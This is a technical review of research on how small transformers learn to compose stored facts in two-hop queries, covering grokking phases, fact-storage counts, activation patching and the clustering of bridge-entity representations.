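This is a reasonable inference. The answer depends on "wife" at every checkpoint, since the test uses only replacements that change the answer. If swapping the layer-5 state at "wife" has little effect, the final position must already have received most of the information it uses from "wife" in lower layers. This would happen if the model looked up all three tokens together. It would also happen if the model completed some kind of second hop in its lower layers, but low accuracy on new II queries makes it unlikely that such a hop works in general.

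It is harder to establish what happens to the memorized answers later. Suppose the model has both circuits after grokking. Swapping in the state from "mother" makes the two-step circuit favour the birth year of Barack's mother, while the memorizing circuit may still favour 1964. The answer changes if the two-step circuit produces the larger logit. Rising causal strength therefore shows that the two-step circuit has become stronger relative to the memorizing circuit. The memorizing circuit could have shrunk, or it could have stayed the same size while the two-step circuit grew.

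In modular addition, excluded loss helped distinguish these possibilities by removing the generalizing circuit's frequencies from the logits. Wang and colleagues had no such measure for composed facts, and they did not isolate the memorizing circuit or measure its size at any checkpoint. The claim that this circuit is gradually removed is therefore an interpretation, which He and colleagues have since challenged.

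Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, give another reason not to infer a model's method just because the bridge entity can be recovered from it. Linear classifiers were no better at recovering the bridge entity from models that generalized to new two-hop questions than from models that had only memorized.

### Counting stored facts

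Efficiency theory depends on the two-step circuit being more efficient. Wang and colleagues explain why it might be by counting how many facts each circuit has to store.

At φ = 7.2, the memorizing circuit stores 40,000 atomic facts and 273,600 composed facts, or 313,600 in total. The two-step circuit stores the 40,000 atomic facts in its lower layers. Its upper layers need a second copy of each fact that occurs as a second hop in training. Only ID facts do, so there are at most 38,000 copies, for a total of at most 78,000.

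Changing φ changes the first total but not the second:

| φ | Composed training facts | Stored by memorizing | Stored by two-step circuit (at most) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 136,800 | 176,800 | 78,000 | 2.3 |
| 7.2 | 273,600 | 313,600 | 78,000 | 4.0 |
| 18 | 684,000 | 724,000 | 78,000 | 9.3 |

Both circuits need the atomic facts, because the model must also answer atomic queries. The difference between them comes down to storing 38,000φ composed answers or one extra copy of each fact used as a second hop. If s is the share of ID facts that occur as second hops in training, the two-step circuit saves

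38,000 × (φ − s)

stored facts. At φ = 7.2, s is almost 1, and the saving is about 235,600.

Johnston and colleagues found independent support for the idea that composing facts requires two copies of each fact. They trained models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on questions about invented people, such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" Earlier research had estimated that transformers can memorize about 2 bits of information per parameter. Johnston and colleagues calculated how much each model must have stored if it kept every fact once, kept every fact twice, or memorized every two-hop answer. The assumption that each fact was stored twice fitted the estimated capacity far better than the other two. They don't consider this conclusive, partly because their own models stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter on single facts.

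Johnston and colleagues also found that training does not always reach a more compact solution when one exists. In one version of their data, each person had four relations and four other properties, and training included ten two-hop questions for every one-hop question. Reducing the loss on a single two-hop question lowered the total loss 2.5 times as much as the same reduction on a one-hop question. Small models memorized two-hop answers and never learned the individual facts much better than chance. Johnston and colleagues suggest that the models had filled their capacity, so learning the facts needed for composition would have meant losing memorized answers.

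The models of Wang and colleagues had more than enough capacity to memorize the facts. Their eight layers have about 57 million parameters, which can store over 100 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. An answer chosen from 2,000 entities takes about 11 bits, so even the 724,000 facts at φ = 18 need only about 8 million bits. Lack of capacity therefore cannot have forced these models to stop memorizing. If storage matters here, it must be through weight decay or some other preference for small solutions.

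### Does the count give a critical ratio?

Raising φ made generalization much faster. Wang and colleagues tried six values from 3.6 to 18, and every model fitted its training data within 25,000 steps. At φ = 18, accuracy on new II queries reached 96.7% before training accuracy saturated, so that model did not show grokking.

They attribute the speed to the growing saving in storage. Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) go further and refer to a threshold that φ must exceed for grokking to happen, and they added synthetic data to real-world facts to raise φ above it. But counting facts cannot produce such a threshold. Each composed fact contains only one second hop, so there can't be more different second hops than composed facts. So s never exceeds φ, and the saving is never negative.

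We can estimate s for any ratio. A given ID fact serves as the second hop in φ training examples on average. With random sampling, the chance that it never does so is about e^(−φ), which gives

s ≈ 1 − e^(−φ).

At φ = 3.6, about 2.7% of ID facts never occur as second hops. At φ = 0.1, training contains only 3,800 composed facts, nearly all with different second hops, yet the two-step circuit still stores about 180 fewer facts than memorization would. By this count, composing never requires storing more facts than memorizing, even in worlds where nobody would expect a model to learn to compose.

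A critical ratio requires the two-step circuit to use some further capacity. It might have a fixed overhead, such as moving the bridge entity to the right place. Wang and colleagues argue that such components become negligible as the number of facts grows, in which case the threshold would approach zero in a large enough world. Alternatively, a second-hop copy of a fact might take more capacity than a memorized answer. If it took three times as much, the two circuits would break even at a φ of about 2.8. Nobody has measured this difference, so the figure is only an illustration.

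*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) compares the number of available two-hop facts with a bound on complexity to derive a condition under which a learner prefers to compose. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a learner could also compose with fewer facts. Wang and colleagues give no critical value of φ and report only that it affects speed.

The effect of φ on speed also has explanations that don't involve storage. Raising φ gives the model more practice with each fact in each role. It also raises the share of possible II queries that appear in training, from about 19% at φ = 3.6 to 95% at φ = 18. Because every entity has 20 outgoing facts in all these worlds, practice, coverage and the storage saving rise together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

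The result at φ = 18 suggests that practice or coverage matters. Over 25,000 steps, weight decay alone would shrink an unused weight by only about 22%, so it had little time to replace one established circuit with another. The model probably learned to compose almost as quickly as it could memorize, and under efficiency theory that removes the delay.

### From stored facts to parameter norm

Efficiency theory concerns parameter norm, and Wang and colleagues use the number of stored facts as a stand-in for it.

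If every stored fact added the same amount to the squared norm, the fourfold difference at φ = 7.2 would give the memorizing circuit about twice the norm of the two-step circuit. But facts may add different amounts. The model must retrieve a memorized answer from a particular combination of three tokens, whereas it retrieves a second-hop copy from a bridge entity and a relation. Facts can also share weights. Varma and colleagues found that memorizing networks needed more norm as their datasets grew, which supports the general direction of the argument. That finding doesn't establish how much norm a second-hop copy needs, and Wang and colleagues did not measure the norm of either circuit.

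They tested one prediction of the theory, that stronger weight decay should speed up grokking. They trained models at φ = 9.0 for 300,000 steps with weight decays of 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3. Accuracy on new II queries rose faster with stronger decay. At a constant learning rate, an unused weight would shrink to about 41% of its original size by the end of the run with a decay of 0.03, to 5% with 0.1, and to almost nothing with 0.3.

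This agrees with efficiency theory but is limited evidence for it. Weight decay acts on every parameter and could help in other ways, such as by changing how quickly the second hop forms. The comparison includes no run without weight decay, which would have shown whether these models need it. It may also rest on a single run per setting. Wang, Yue and colleagues state in the conference version of the paper, *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, that they did not extensively repeat their experiments, though preliminary checks suggested the results were robust to randomness.

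### Dataset size or ratio?

Wang and colleagues argue that the distribution of the data, such as the ratio φ, matters, not the critical dataset size that Varma and colleagues proposed.

To separate the effect of size from that of the ratio, the experiment held φ at 9.0 and increased the number of entities from 2,000 to 5,000 and 10,000. The training set grew from 382,000 examples to 1.91 million. With accuracy plotted against passes through the data, the gap between the training and II test curves stayed about the same, and OO accuracy stayed at zero. Based on the fact count, size alone should not change the circuits' relative efficiency. Both circuits have to store five times as many facts in the largest world, so memorizing still takes about 4.9 times as many facts as composing.

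With 512 examples per step, one pass through the data takes about 750 steps in the smallest world and 3,700 in the largest, so the same number of passes means about five times as many steps in the largest world. Over 100 passes, weight decay alone would shrink an unused weight to about 47% of its size in the smallest world and 2% in the largest. If weight decay alone determined the speed of the transition, the larger world should have needed fewer passes. It didn't, which suggests that the number of times a model sees each example matters too.

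Venuto and Venuto report that, in runs that presented atomic facts in an additional format, the model learned their 200-entity world in fewer steps than the full one. They attribute this to the smaller world's density, since every entity in it has all 20 relations. But a pass through the smaller world also takes far fewer steps, so part of the difference could come from how often the model saw each fact.

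Varma and colleagues' critical size applies to a single task, in which adding data doesn't change the efficiency of the generalizing circuit. This is true of addition modulo 113. It is also nearly true when researchers add composed facts to a world of 2,000 entities, because the two-step circuit never has to store more than 78,000 facts. The experiment rules out a fixed number of examples that would apply to every world, but Varma and colleagues had not proposed one.

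In that fixed world, the training set contains 40,000 + 38,000φ examples, so the ratio φ determines the dataset size, and any critical value of φ would also be a critical dataset size. Adding entities changes the task, much as raising the modulus would in arithmetic, because the two-step circuit must also store the new atomic facts. The critical dataset size should therefore grow with the number of entities. The original theory then predicts a constant critical ratio, provided that the facts the rule uses are counted as part of what the circuit must store.

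How fast the required data grows probably depends on the kind of world. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) proves a bound for models that generalize on a two-hop task by recognizing which inputs lead to the same intermediate result. The data needed for complete in-distribution generalization grows as n^c, where n is the number of tokens and c is at least 2 and below 2.5. In the worlds of Wang and colleagues, by contrast, the training set at a fixed φ grows only in proportion to the number of entities, since each entity has 20 outgoing facts. A ratio that works in these worlds may not work in worlds with a different structure.

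An ungrokking experiment could test whether a critical ratio exists. Researchers would continue training a model that composes reliably, using every atomic fact but only a few of the composed ones. If the fact count accurately predicts how much norm each circuit needs, the model should keep composing however few composed facts remain. If second-hop copies need more norm than memorized answers, accuracy on new II queries should collapse below some value of φ. Wang and colleagues report no such experiment. They varied φ from the start of training, which mostly measures how quickly a model finds the two-step circuit.

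## The 2025 experiment that separated three training phases

Wang and colleagues tested their models on II and OO queries but not on the two mixed types, so they could not tell from accuracy which of the two OOD facts made an OO query fail. Ye and colleagues also tested the mixed types and found that a model learns to answer OI queries, but well after it has learned II queries. The conference version of their paper is called *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025).

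They adapted the 2024 code and kept the 2,000 entities, the 95% share of ID facts, the ratio φ = 7.2, the 8-layer model and the weight decay of 0.1. They doubled the number of examples per step to 1,024 and let training run for up to three weeks. Accuracy improved in this order:

| Phase | Training facts | II queries | OI queries | IO and OO queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: memorization | Rises quickly | Very low | Very low | Fail |
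| II: in-distribution generalization | Stays high | Rises | Mostly fail | Fail |
| III: cross-distribution generalization | Stays high | Stays high | Rises slowly | Fail |

In Phase II, the model learns to answer "When was Barack's wife born?" In Phase III, it learns to answer "When was Craig's sister born?", although Craig's sister never appeared in a composed training fact. It never learns to answer "What is the home town of Barack's wife?", because Michelle's home town is an OOD fact.

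An OOD fact in the first hop therefore delays success, while an OOD fact in the second hop prevents it, regardless of the first fact. The two-step circuit from 2024 would behave this way, because its upper layers hold only the facts that training used as second hops. The circuit has every fact that an OI query needs, but its lower layers must represent Michelle in a form that the upper layers can use, even when they reach her through Craig.

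Phase III therefore does not contradict the 2024 finding of zero accuracy on OO queries. The 2024 model might have answered some OI queries if it had been tested on them, or its training might have ended too early.

### A replication, and how long the phases last

Ye and colleagues define the phases according to which accuracy is rising, not by step counts. In a replication published in August 2026, Zhang and colleagues trained their model for 3.5 million steps, which took 263 hours. The model reached perfect accuracy on II queries and then improved on OI queries, but it stayed near chance on IO and OO queries.

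Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement on OI queries as partial in one place and report accuracy of over 80% in another. The two descriptions are compatible, because the model learned to answer all II queries but only most OI queries. Since they followed the earlier recipes for both the training data and the test queries, their result shows that the order of the phases is reproducible in this world. It is weaker evidence about worlds with a different structure.

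Step counts from the two groups are hard to compare because Zhang and colleagues used 1,024 examples on each of four processors, or 4,096 per step, against 512 in 2024. Converting steps to passes through the 313,600 training examples makes the runs look more alike:

| Run | Point in training | Steps | Passes (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Training facts fitted | 14,000 | 23 |
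| | II accuracy close to 100% | 700,000 | 1,140 |
| | End of training | 2,000,000 | 3,270 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Checkpoint during memorization | 3,000 | 39 |
| | Checkpoint during II generalization | 100,000 | 1,310 |
| | End of training | 3,500,000 | 45,700 |

The two checkpoints from the replication are examples of their stages and don't mark where a stage began or ended. Still, the later model was generalizing to II queries after a similar number of passes to the earlier model and only a seventh of the steps. Weight decay acts once per step, so if it alone determined how quickly the models generalized, the later model should have needed about as many steps as the earlier one. In the 2024 comparison of worlds of different sizes, the number of passes also seemed to matter more than the number of steps.

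The table also shows that the 2024 model was trained on each example about 3,300 times, compared with 45,700 times in the replication. Even a test on OI queries might therefore have measured the model before Phase III was complete.

### Composing facts that were never stated

Ye and colleagues next changed the training data to find out which parts each phase requires. In one run they removed all the atomic facts and trained only on composed ones, and the model still learned to answer new II queries. For example, it could answer when Barack's wife was born without any training example stating who she was.

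The composed facts contain enough information to identify the bridge entity indirectly. "Barack's wife" and "Malia's mother" each begin about seven composed training facts. If both lead to Michelle, they will share two or three second relations on average, such as "college" and "employer", and the answers will always match. If two phrases lead to different people, their answers to a shared relation will match only about once in 2,000 cases. A model can therefore learn to treat "Barack's wife" and "Malia's mother" alike, and use an answer it has seen for one to answer a new question about the other. This requires some internal representation of Michelle, but that representation need not be related to the token "Michelle".

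When Ye and colleagues added the ID atomic facts back, the model generalized to II queries much earlier. They left OOD facts out of both runs to keep the comparison fair.

Efficiency theory gives one possible reason for the speed-up. Without atomic facts, the memorizing circuit has to store 273,600 composed answers, while the two-step circuit has to store up to 38,000 first hops and 38,000 second hops, or 76,000 facts. Adding the 38,000 ID atomic facts raises the memorizing total to 311,600 but leaves the two-step total unchanged, since the lower layers already hold those facts in some form. The ratio of the memorizing total to the two-step total therefore rises from 3.6 to 4.1.

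That is a small change for such a large effect, and there is a more direct explanation. Because of causal masking, training on (Barack, wife) → Michelle also shapes the state the second hop starts from, so the model no longer has to learn from matching answers that Barack's wife and Malia's mother are the same person. Ye and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. Their experiment doesn't separate it from the efficiency account, because adding the atomic facts makes both changes at once.

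Phase III depends more heavily on the atomic facts. In a run trained on the composed facts and the OOD atomic facts but no ID atomic facts, accuracy on OI queries stayed near chance throughout. The model had learned that Craig's sister is Michelle, and it had also been trained on composed facts that pass through Michelle, but nothing in training required it to represent her the same way in both cases. ID atomic facts supply that connection because (Barack, wife) occurs both in an atomic fact that names Michelle and in composed facts that pass through her.

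ID atomic facts speed up Phase II but aren't required for it, whereas Phase III does not seem to happen without them. Both phases require composed facts. When Venuto and Venuto removed all composed facts from training in their smaller world, the model failed even on II queries.

### Each fact needs practice as a second hop

The model might fail on IO queries because OOD facts appear in no composed fact at all, or specifically because they never appear as second hops. To test which, Ye and colleagues took a set of ID facts and removed every composed training fact that used one of them as its second hop.

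Suppose that (Michelle, brother) → Craig is one of these facts. Training can still include "What is the job of Michelle's brother?", where the fact is the first hop, but not "Who is the brother of Malia's mother?", where it is the second. The test then asks "Who is the brother of Barack's wife?", which also uses the fact as the second hop.

The model consistently failed such queries, while its accuracy on others was unaffected. Ye and colleagues first ran this experiment on composed facts alone, then repeated it with the full training data, which also included (Michelle, brother) → Craig as an atomic fact. The model still failed, which showed that it could not use a fact as the second step of a composition even when it had learned that fact and used it as the first step.

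The paper calls this requirement a "query-level training match". The model must have seen the second fact as the second hop of some training query, but it need not have seen the test query itself. For example, if it was trained on a question about Malia's mother's brother, it has seen the fact about Michelle's brother as a second hop and can then answer the question about Barack's wife's brother.

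In the standard training data, random sampling leaves only about 28 of the 38,000 ID facts without practice as the second hop, so a model can approach perfect accuracy on II queries, and the researchers had to create the gap on purpose. The experiment also changes what the ID label means, because an ID fact without practice as the second hop is no better in that position than an OOD fact.

The model also seems to generalize sooner to queries whose second fact appeared more often as a second hop in training. Ye and colleagues took a checkpoint from partway through generalization, grouped the test queries by this frequency, and found higher accuracy in the higher-frequency groups.

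The paper's appendix is inconsistent about which queries these were. It describes a checkpoint early in Phase II at which accuracy on OI queries had reached about 50%, and then reports averages over II queries, but the graph's caption labels those averages as accuracy on OI queries. "OI" is probably a mistake for "II" in both places, because OI accuracy should still be low early in Phase II and the main text states the result for II queries. The trend would make sense for OI queries too, because their second hops are also ID facts, but it would then describe Phase III.

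Ye and colleagues take this trend as further evidence that practice causes the improvement. It is weaker evidence than the removal experiment because they did not control how often each fact appeared. Some entities have more facts leading to them, and in the rebuilt world of Zhang and colleagues the number varied around an average of 20. If many facts lead to Michelle, each fact about her will tend to appear as a second hop more often, but the model also gets more practice at identifying Michelle. With random sampling, these differences would account for almost 40% of the variation in how often facts appear as second hops. Varying how often different facts about the same entity appear as second hops would remove the problem.

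The need for practice also appears in models trained on English text. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. During this initial training, one group of people also appeared in composed sentences, while a second group appeared only in biographies. The researchers then trained the models further on questions about three quarters of the first group and tested them on everyone else.

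With the best mixture of composed text, the model correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about the remaining people in the first group. For the second group, it answered only 1–2% correctly with every mixture, even though with the best one it correctly answered 82% of single-fact questions about the same people. With some of the other mixtures, it knew fewer than half of the single facts, so its failure to combine them means little. When the composed sentences always named the intermediate person, two-hop accuracy was only 2% even for the first group.

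These results support the general point that knowing facts isn't enough to compose them. They don't isolate the second hop, because people in the second group were linked only to each other and so were missing from both positions. Karmim and colleagues had no equivalent of the OI queries on which Ye and colleagues' models succeeded.

Ye and colleagues' claim that a fact has to appear as the second hop of a composed query now looks too strong. Venuto and Venuto obtained correct answers to OO queries by presenting atomic facts, both ID and OOD, in the input position of a second hop. Presenting a fact in that position may be enough, provided that other facts connect that format to real compositions.

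### What a phase is

The phases in modular addition and those in fact composition have similar names but different definitions. Nanda and colleagues divided training by measurements of the network's internals, while Ye and colleagues divided it by accuracy on different types of query. Phase II in Ye and colleagues' scheme starts when the model begins to answer new II queries, so the two-step circuit may have started to form during Phase I.

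The order of the phases is better established than the boundaries between them. In the 2024 experiments, II accuracy had already begun to rise before the model finished fitting its training data, and at φ = 18 Phases I and II almost coincided. Phase III was missing when OOD facts made up half or more of the atomic facts, and it was unsteady in a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

A smooth accuracy curve also averages over thousands of queries, so each query might switch from wrong to right suddenly while the average climbs slowly. If facts practiced more often as second hops become usable earlier, then halfway through Phase II the model composes reliably with some facts and still fails with others. Ye and colleagues compared groups of queries at a single checkpoint, which reveals differences between facts. Following individual queries across checkpoints would also show how abruptly each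 fact becomes usable.

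## Clustering of bridge-entity representations as a sign of progress

Accuracy shows when a model starts to answer II and OI queries, but not what has changed inside it, so Ye and colleagues examined the hidden states that represent bridge entities. As training continues, different descriptions of the same entity, such as "Barack's wife" and "Malia's mother", produce increasingly similar states. The states from ID facts converge first and those from OOD facts later, in the same order as the phases.

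### Locating the bridge entity

To find these states, Ye and colleagues used cross-query patching, their version of activation patching. In the earlier example, replacing the state at "father" in (Sasha, father, college) with the state at "wife" from a query about Barack's wife changes the answer from "Columbia" to "Princeton", Michelle's college. If the source query is (Barack, wife, birth year), patching the last position in a late layer could produce "1964", because the state there may already contain the source query's answer. Ye and colleagues counted a patch as successful only if it produced the equivalent of "Princeton".

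They tried many pairs of queries at different layers and positions. In Phases II and III, patching worked mainly in the middle layers at the first relation ("wife" and "father" here). The 2024 experiments had found the handover between the two hops in the same place. Ye and colleagues used layer 5 of 8 at that position for their later measurements.

In Phase I, patching almost never worked at any layer or position. Ye and colleagues conclude that the states needed for composition emerge only when the model begins to generalize. But a patch succeeds only if the state represents Michelle in a usable form and the later layers can look up her college from it. In Phase I, the model cannot yet do the second hop for new queries, so patching would fail even if the state at "wife" were in its final form.

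### Readable before it is usable

Ye and colleagues also tested whether the bridge entity could be read from the layer-5 state. In immediate probing, they applied the logit lens to the state directly. In full-run probing, they put the state into the same position of a random query, let the remaining layers process it, and decoded the result. The table gives the share of cases in which each test recovered the correct entity:

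| Test | First hop | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate probing | ID | 92.1% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| Immediate probing | OOD | 67.7% | 81.3% | 99.8% |
| Full-run probing | ID | 97.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Full-run probing | OOD | 83.7% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

Both tests agree that, with an ID first hop, the bridge entity was nearly always readable before the model could answer new II queries.

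Zhang and colleagues found that the bridge entity was not yet clearly represented at step 3,000, during memorization, although the logit lens already gave the final answer a noticeable probability. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 92.1%, because they measured probabilities, and a token can rank first with a low probability. The two groups may also have examined different points in Phase I.

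Ye and colleagues' data support their second claim less well. They say that ID-derived and OOD-derived bridge entities are about equally readable in Phase II, although the model can answer II queries but not OI queries. Full-run probing supports this, at 99.9% for ID and 98.6% for OOD, but immediate probing failed in 1.2% of cases with an ID first hop and 18.7% with an OOD one. This gap closed in Phase III, when the model learned to answer OI queries, so immediate readability does follow the change in behaviour.

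It still can't fully explain that change. If the model could use every readable bridge entity, it would have answered most OI queries in Phase II, when immediate probing already recovered the bridge entity for 81.3% of them. The full-run result shows that the later layers can turn nearly all of these states into the right name. Training on OOD atomic facts teaches them to do that, but not to start a second hop from the same state.

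A model can also use intermediate states that the logit lens cannot decode. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* describes a two-hop task in which random tables map each pair of tokens from a set of 50 to another token. A model trained only on complete two-hop examples grouped its states by their intermediate value, but the logit lens could not decode that value at any layer. In a second run, training also included all 2,500 single-step facts, and the logit lens could decode the value from layer 3 onwards. The second run also used one table for both steps instead of two, so the single-step facts may not account for the whole difference, but they are the most likely cause because nothing else in training links an intermediate state to a particular token.

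### Two cosine scores

Since readability explained so little, Ye and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between states for the same bridge entity. Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of two vectors and is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

For a bridge entity such as Michelle, let x₁, …, xₙ be the layer-5 states from ID facts that lead to her, and let y₁, …, yₘ be those from OOD facts. The centroid μ is the average of the ID-derived states:

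μ = (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n

Ye and colleagues describe their two scores in words. As formulas, they are

ID cohesion = (1/n) · Σ cos(xᵢ, μ)

OOD alignment = (1/m) · Σ cos(yⱼ, μ)

averaged over all bridge entities.

Real states have 768 numbers, but two are enough to show how the scores behave. Suppose that two ID facts and one OOD fact lead to Michelle:

| Stage | ID-derived states | OOD-derived state | ID cohesion | OOD alignment |
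|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before clustering | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.71 | −0.14 |
| ID-derived states cluster | (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.99 | −0.14 |
| OOD-derived state joins them | (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.99 | 0.88 |

Before clustering, the two ID-derived states are perpendicular, but their cohesion is already 0.71 because each state is part of the centroid it is compared with. For n perpendicular states of equal length, cohesion is 1/√n. In the standard world, about 19 ID facts lead to each entity, so cohesion starts at about 0.23. OOD-derived states don't contribute to the centroid, so their alignment starts at zero. Equal cohesion and alignment scores therefore don't indicate equal similarity.

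A common direction shared by all the layer-5 states would be a bigger problem. If any two states of equal length had a cosine of q, whichever entities they represented, cohesion would be

√(1/n + (1 − 1/n)·q)

With n = 19 and q = 0.5, cohesion would be 0.73 and OOD alignment about 0.69 even if the states did not cluster by entity. Ruling this out requires a baseline of the similarity between states for different entities. Ye and colleagues don't report one, so part of the rise in their scores could come from all the states becoming more alike.

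The replication results make this less likely. Zhang and colleagues averaged the ID-derived states for each entity and compared these averages between entities. Pairs of entities had more similar states if they shared more neighbouring entities or more incoming relations, but the average similarity stayed close to zero however many outgoing relations they shared. Different entities therefore seem to have nearly perpendicular states on average, at least in the trained model. Zhang and colleagues did not track this baseline during training.

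*Characterizing Pattern Matching* measures clustering against a baseline. Its score is the average cosine between states that share an intermediate value minus the average between states that don't. A direction common to all states raises both averages, so it largely cancels out. The score was higher when the training data gave more evidence that two first halves were interchangeable, meaning that they more often led to the same answer when followed by the same third token. Inputs with a step that never occurred in training showed no clustering. States can therefore cluster by intermediate value in a two-hop task, but this doesn't show how much of the rise in ID cohesion comes from such clustering.

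### Clusters can form before accuracy rises

In Ye and colleagues' main run, ID cohesion rose steadily along with II accuracy. OOD alignment began to rise later, along with OI accuracy. They also mapped the states for one randomly chosen bridge entity in two dimensions. The states were scattered in Phase I, those from ID facts formed a tight cluster in Phase II, and those from OOD facts moved towards it in Phase III.

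The link between cohesion and II accuracy was weaker in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a larger model that Ye and colleagues trained on the same data. Cohesion levelled off early, while II accuracy rose only gradually. OOD alignment and OI accuracy remained closely linked, fluctuating widely but together. Ye and colleagues don't say which of the larger model's layers they used for the cohesion and alignment scores.

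The paper reports the same early clustering in an 8-layer model trained on three-hop queries, such as "Which college did Barack's wife's brother attend?", where the bridge entities are Michelle and Craig. It measures cohesion for the first bridge entity at the first relation in layer 5, and for the second at the second relation in layer 6. In the main text, cohesion stabilizes early and accuracy follows gradually, but the appendix describes both cohesion scores as rising "in concert" with accuracy. Because of this inconsistency, the Qwen run is the clearer example.

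The three-hop results do match the two-hop results for OOD facts. Of the seven query types with an OOD fact, the model improved significantly on just one, in which only the first-hop fact was OOD. Accuracy on these queries closely followed the OOD alignment of the first bridge entity.

Ye and colleagues conclude that clustering is necessary but not sufficient for generalization. A model has to represent Michelle consistently and also learn to look up facts from that representation. In the small model, both abilities seem to develop during Phase II, so cohesion and II accuracy rise together. In Qwen, the representation comes first and the second hop takes longer to learn. He and colleagues saw a similar order in models that share weights between layers, where the bridge entity became readable before the model learned to use it.

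This also explains why OOD alignment is a better predictor of OI accuracy. By Phase III, the model has learned the second hops that OI queries need. The remaining obstacle is that the state for Craig's sister doesn't yet resemble the other states for Michelle.

The Qwen run is good evidence that clustering isn't sufficient. The evidence that it is necessary is weaker, consisting mostly of successful runs in which clusters were present. Ye and colleagues did not break up the clusters while leaving the rest of the model intact.

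*Characterizing Pattern Matching* provides a partial counterexample from a different task. The second of the three input tokens helps to determine the intermediate value, as usual, but it also affects the second step directly. It is as if the answer to a question about Barack's wife depended on both Michelle and the word "wife". After 36,000 epochs, a model correctly answered 96% of held-out queries. Its states clustered by the combination of the intermediate value and the second token, with almost no clustering by intermediate value alone.

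Training included about four fifths of all possible queries of this kind, so the model did not have to generalize very far. The result still limits the claim that clustering by bridge entity is necessary. The model grouped inputs it could treat alike, which in this task meant several groups for each intermediate value. In the standard world, the birth year of Barack's wife depends on "Barack" and "wife" only through Michelle, so one cluster per bridge entity is enough.

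Cosine similarity is also an imperfect measure of whether two states are interchangeable, because it depends on every direction in the state, while the second hop may use only a few. Two states could differ greatly in directions that the later layers don't use and still lead to the same answer.

### Why OOD facts join the clusters

The ID-derived states for Michelle converge because training includes composed facts that pass through her from Barack and from Malia. The state for Craig's sister eventually joins the same cluster, even though no composed training fact passes through Michelle from Craig.

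In Ye and colleagues' explanation, causal masking gives atomic and two-hop queries about Barack's wife the same state at "wife", so ID atomic facts link the states used for composition to the entities' names. The OOD atomic fact (Craig, sister) → Michelle trains another state to produce the same name. According to Ye and colleagues, training gradually moves this state into the ID cluster, where the second hop can use it.

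The pull is the least certain part of this explanation, because two states can both give "Michelle" the highest logit and still point in quite different directions. Ye and colleagues attribute the pull to frequent training on atomic facts. Weight decay might also contribute if one shared format for Michelle requires less parameter norm than several. If so, stronger regularization should speed up the alignment.

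They have better evidence for the link between names and composition. In one run, they removed some ID atomic facts from training, such as (Barack, wife) → Michelle, but kept the composed facts that used them. They also kept other atomic facts leading to the same entities, such as (Malia, mother) → Michelle. The model still learned to name Barack's wife, at the same time as it learned to answer new II queries. The composed facts apparently brought the state for Barack's wife close to the one for Malia's mother, which the model already associated with the name "Michelle".

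Removing every ID atomic fact from training broke this link. The models stayed near chance on OI queries and lost their early ability to name some ID bridge entities. Apparently, they came to use separate states for composition and naming, so training on Craig's sister would have improved only the naming.

The balance between ID and OOD facts may matter too. Ye and colleagues trained models with three other splits, keeping the total number of atomic facts the same. The table adds what each split means in the standard world, where an average of 20 facts lead to each entity:

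| ID : OOD | ID facts leading to each entity | OOD facts leading to each entity | Possible composed facts per ID fact | Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 : 5 (main run) | 19 | 1 | 19 | Yes |
| 80 : 20 | 16 | 4 | 16 | Yes |
| 50 : 50 | 10 | 10 | 10 | No |
| 30 : 70 | 6 | 14 | 6 | No |

All the models reached Phase II. OOD alignment and OI accuracy rose together at 80:20, but both stayed low at 50:50 and 30:70. Ye and colleagues conclude that ID facts must greatly outnumber OOD facts for the OOD-derived states to join the clusters.

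But the experiment doesn't isolate that balance. Ye and colleagues say they kept the ratio of composed training facts to ID facts constant. If so, the 50:50 run had little more than half as many composed facts as the main run, and so fewer examples that use each bridge entity. A shortage of composed facts could also explain the failure.

In the standard world, the 30:70 run could not have used the main run's ratio of 7.2, because ID facts can form only about six composed facts each at that split. Either the ratio was lower or the data differed in some other way. A cleaner experiment would keep the ID facts and composed facts fixed and add OOD facts.

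### Is success on OI queries an illusion?

Ye and colleagues call the model's success on OI queries "illusory" and write that the model "cheats". They argue that it succeeds only because atomic and two-hop queries happen to begin with the same tokens, and that it has not learned to apply a relation from an atomic fact as the first step of a composition.

The same evidence fits a more ordinary description, in which the model infers that Craig's sister is Michelle and then looks up Michelle's birth year, as it learned to do from other queries about her. Composing facts normally involves reusing an intermediate result, however it was reached. Guessing can't explain the high accuracy, because the facts are random. Cross-query patching also worked with OOD-derived states in Phase III, which shows that the later layers use those states as bridge entities.

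The model acquired this ability because the atomic and two-hop queries share a beginning. The ability is still real, but it may be narrow. If the tokens came in a different order, such as (birth year, wife, Barack), the atomic query (wife, Barack) would not be the beginning of the two-hop query, and causal masking would not guarantee that the two produce the same state for Barack's wife. OI generalization might take longer in that format or never appear. The shared beginning also doesn't help with an OOD fact in a later hop, which fits the failures on IO queries and on most three-hop queries with OOD facts.

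### Does clustering cause generalization?

The cosine scores show that clustering accompanies generalization. Zhang and colleagues tested more directly whether the states for one entity become interchangeable. In composed training queries, such as "When was Barack's wife born?", they replaced the layer-5 bridge state with one from an ID fact, such as (Malia, mother) → Michelle, or from an OOD fact, such as (Craig, sister) → Michelle. The swap succeeded if the model still answered "1964".

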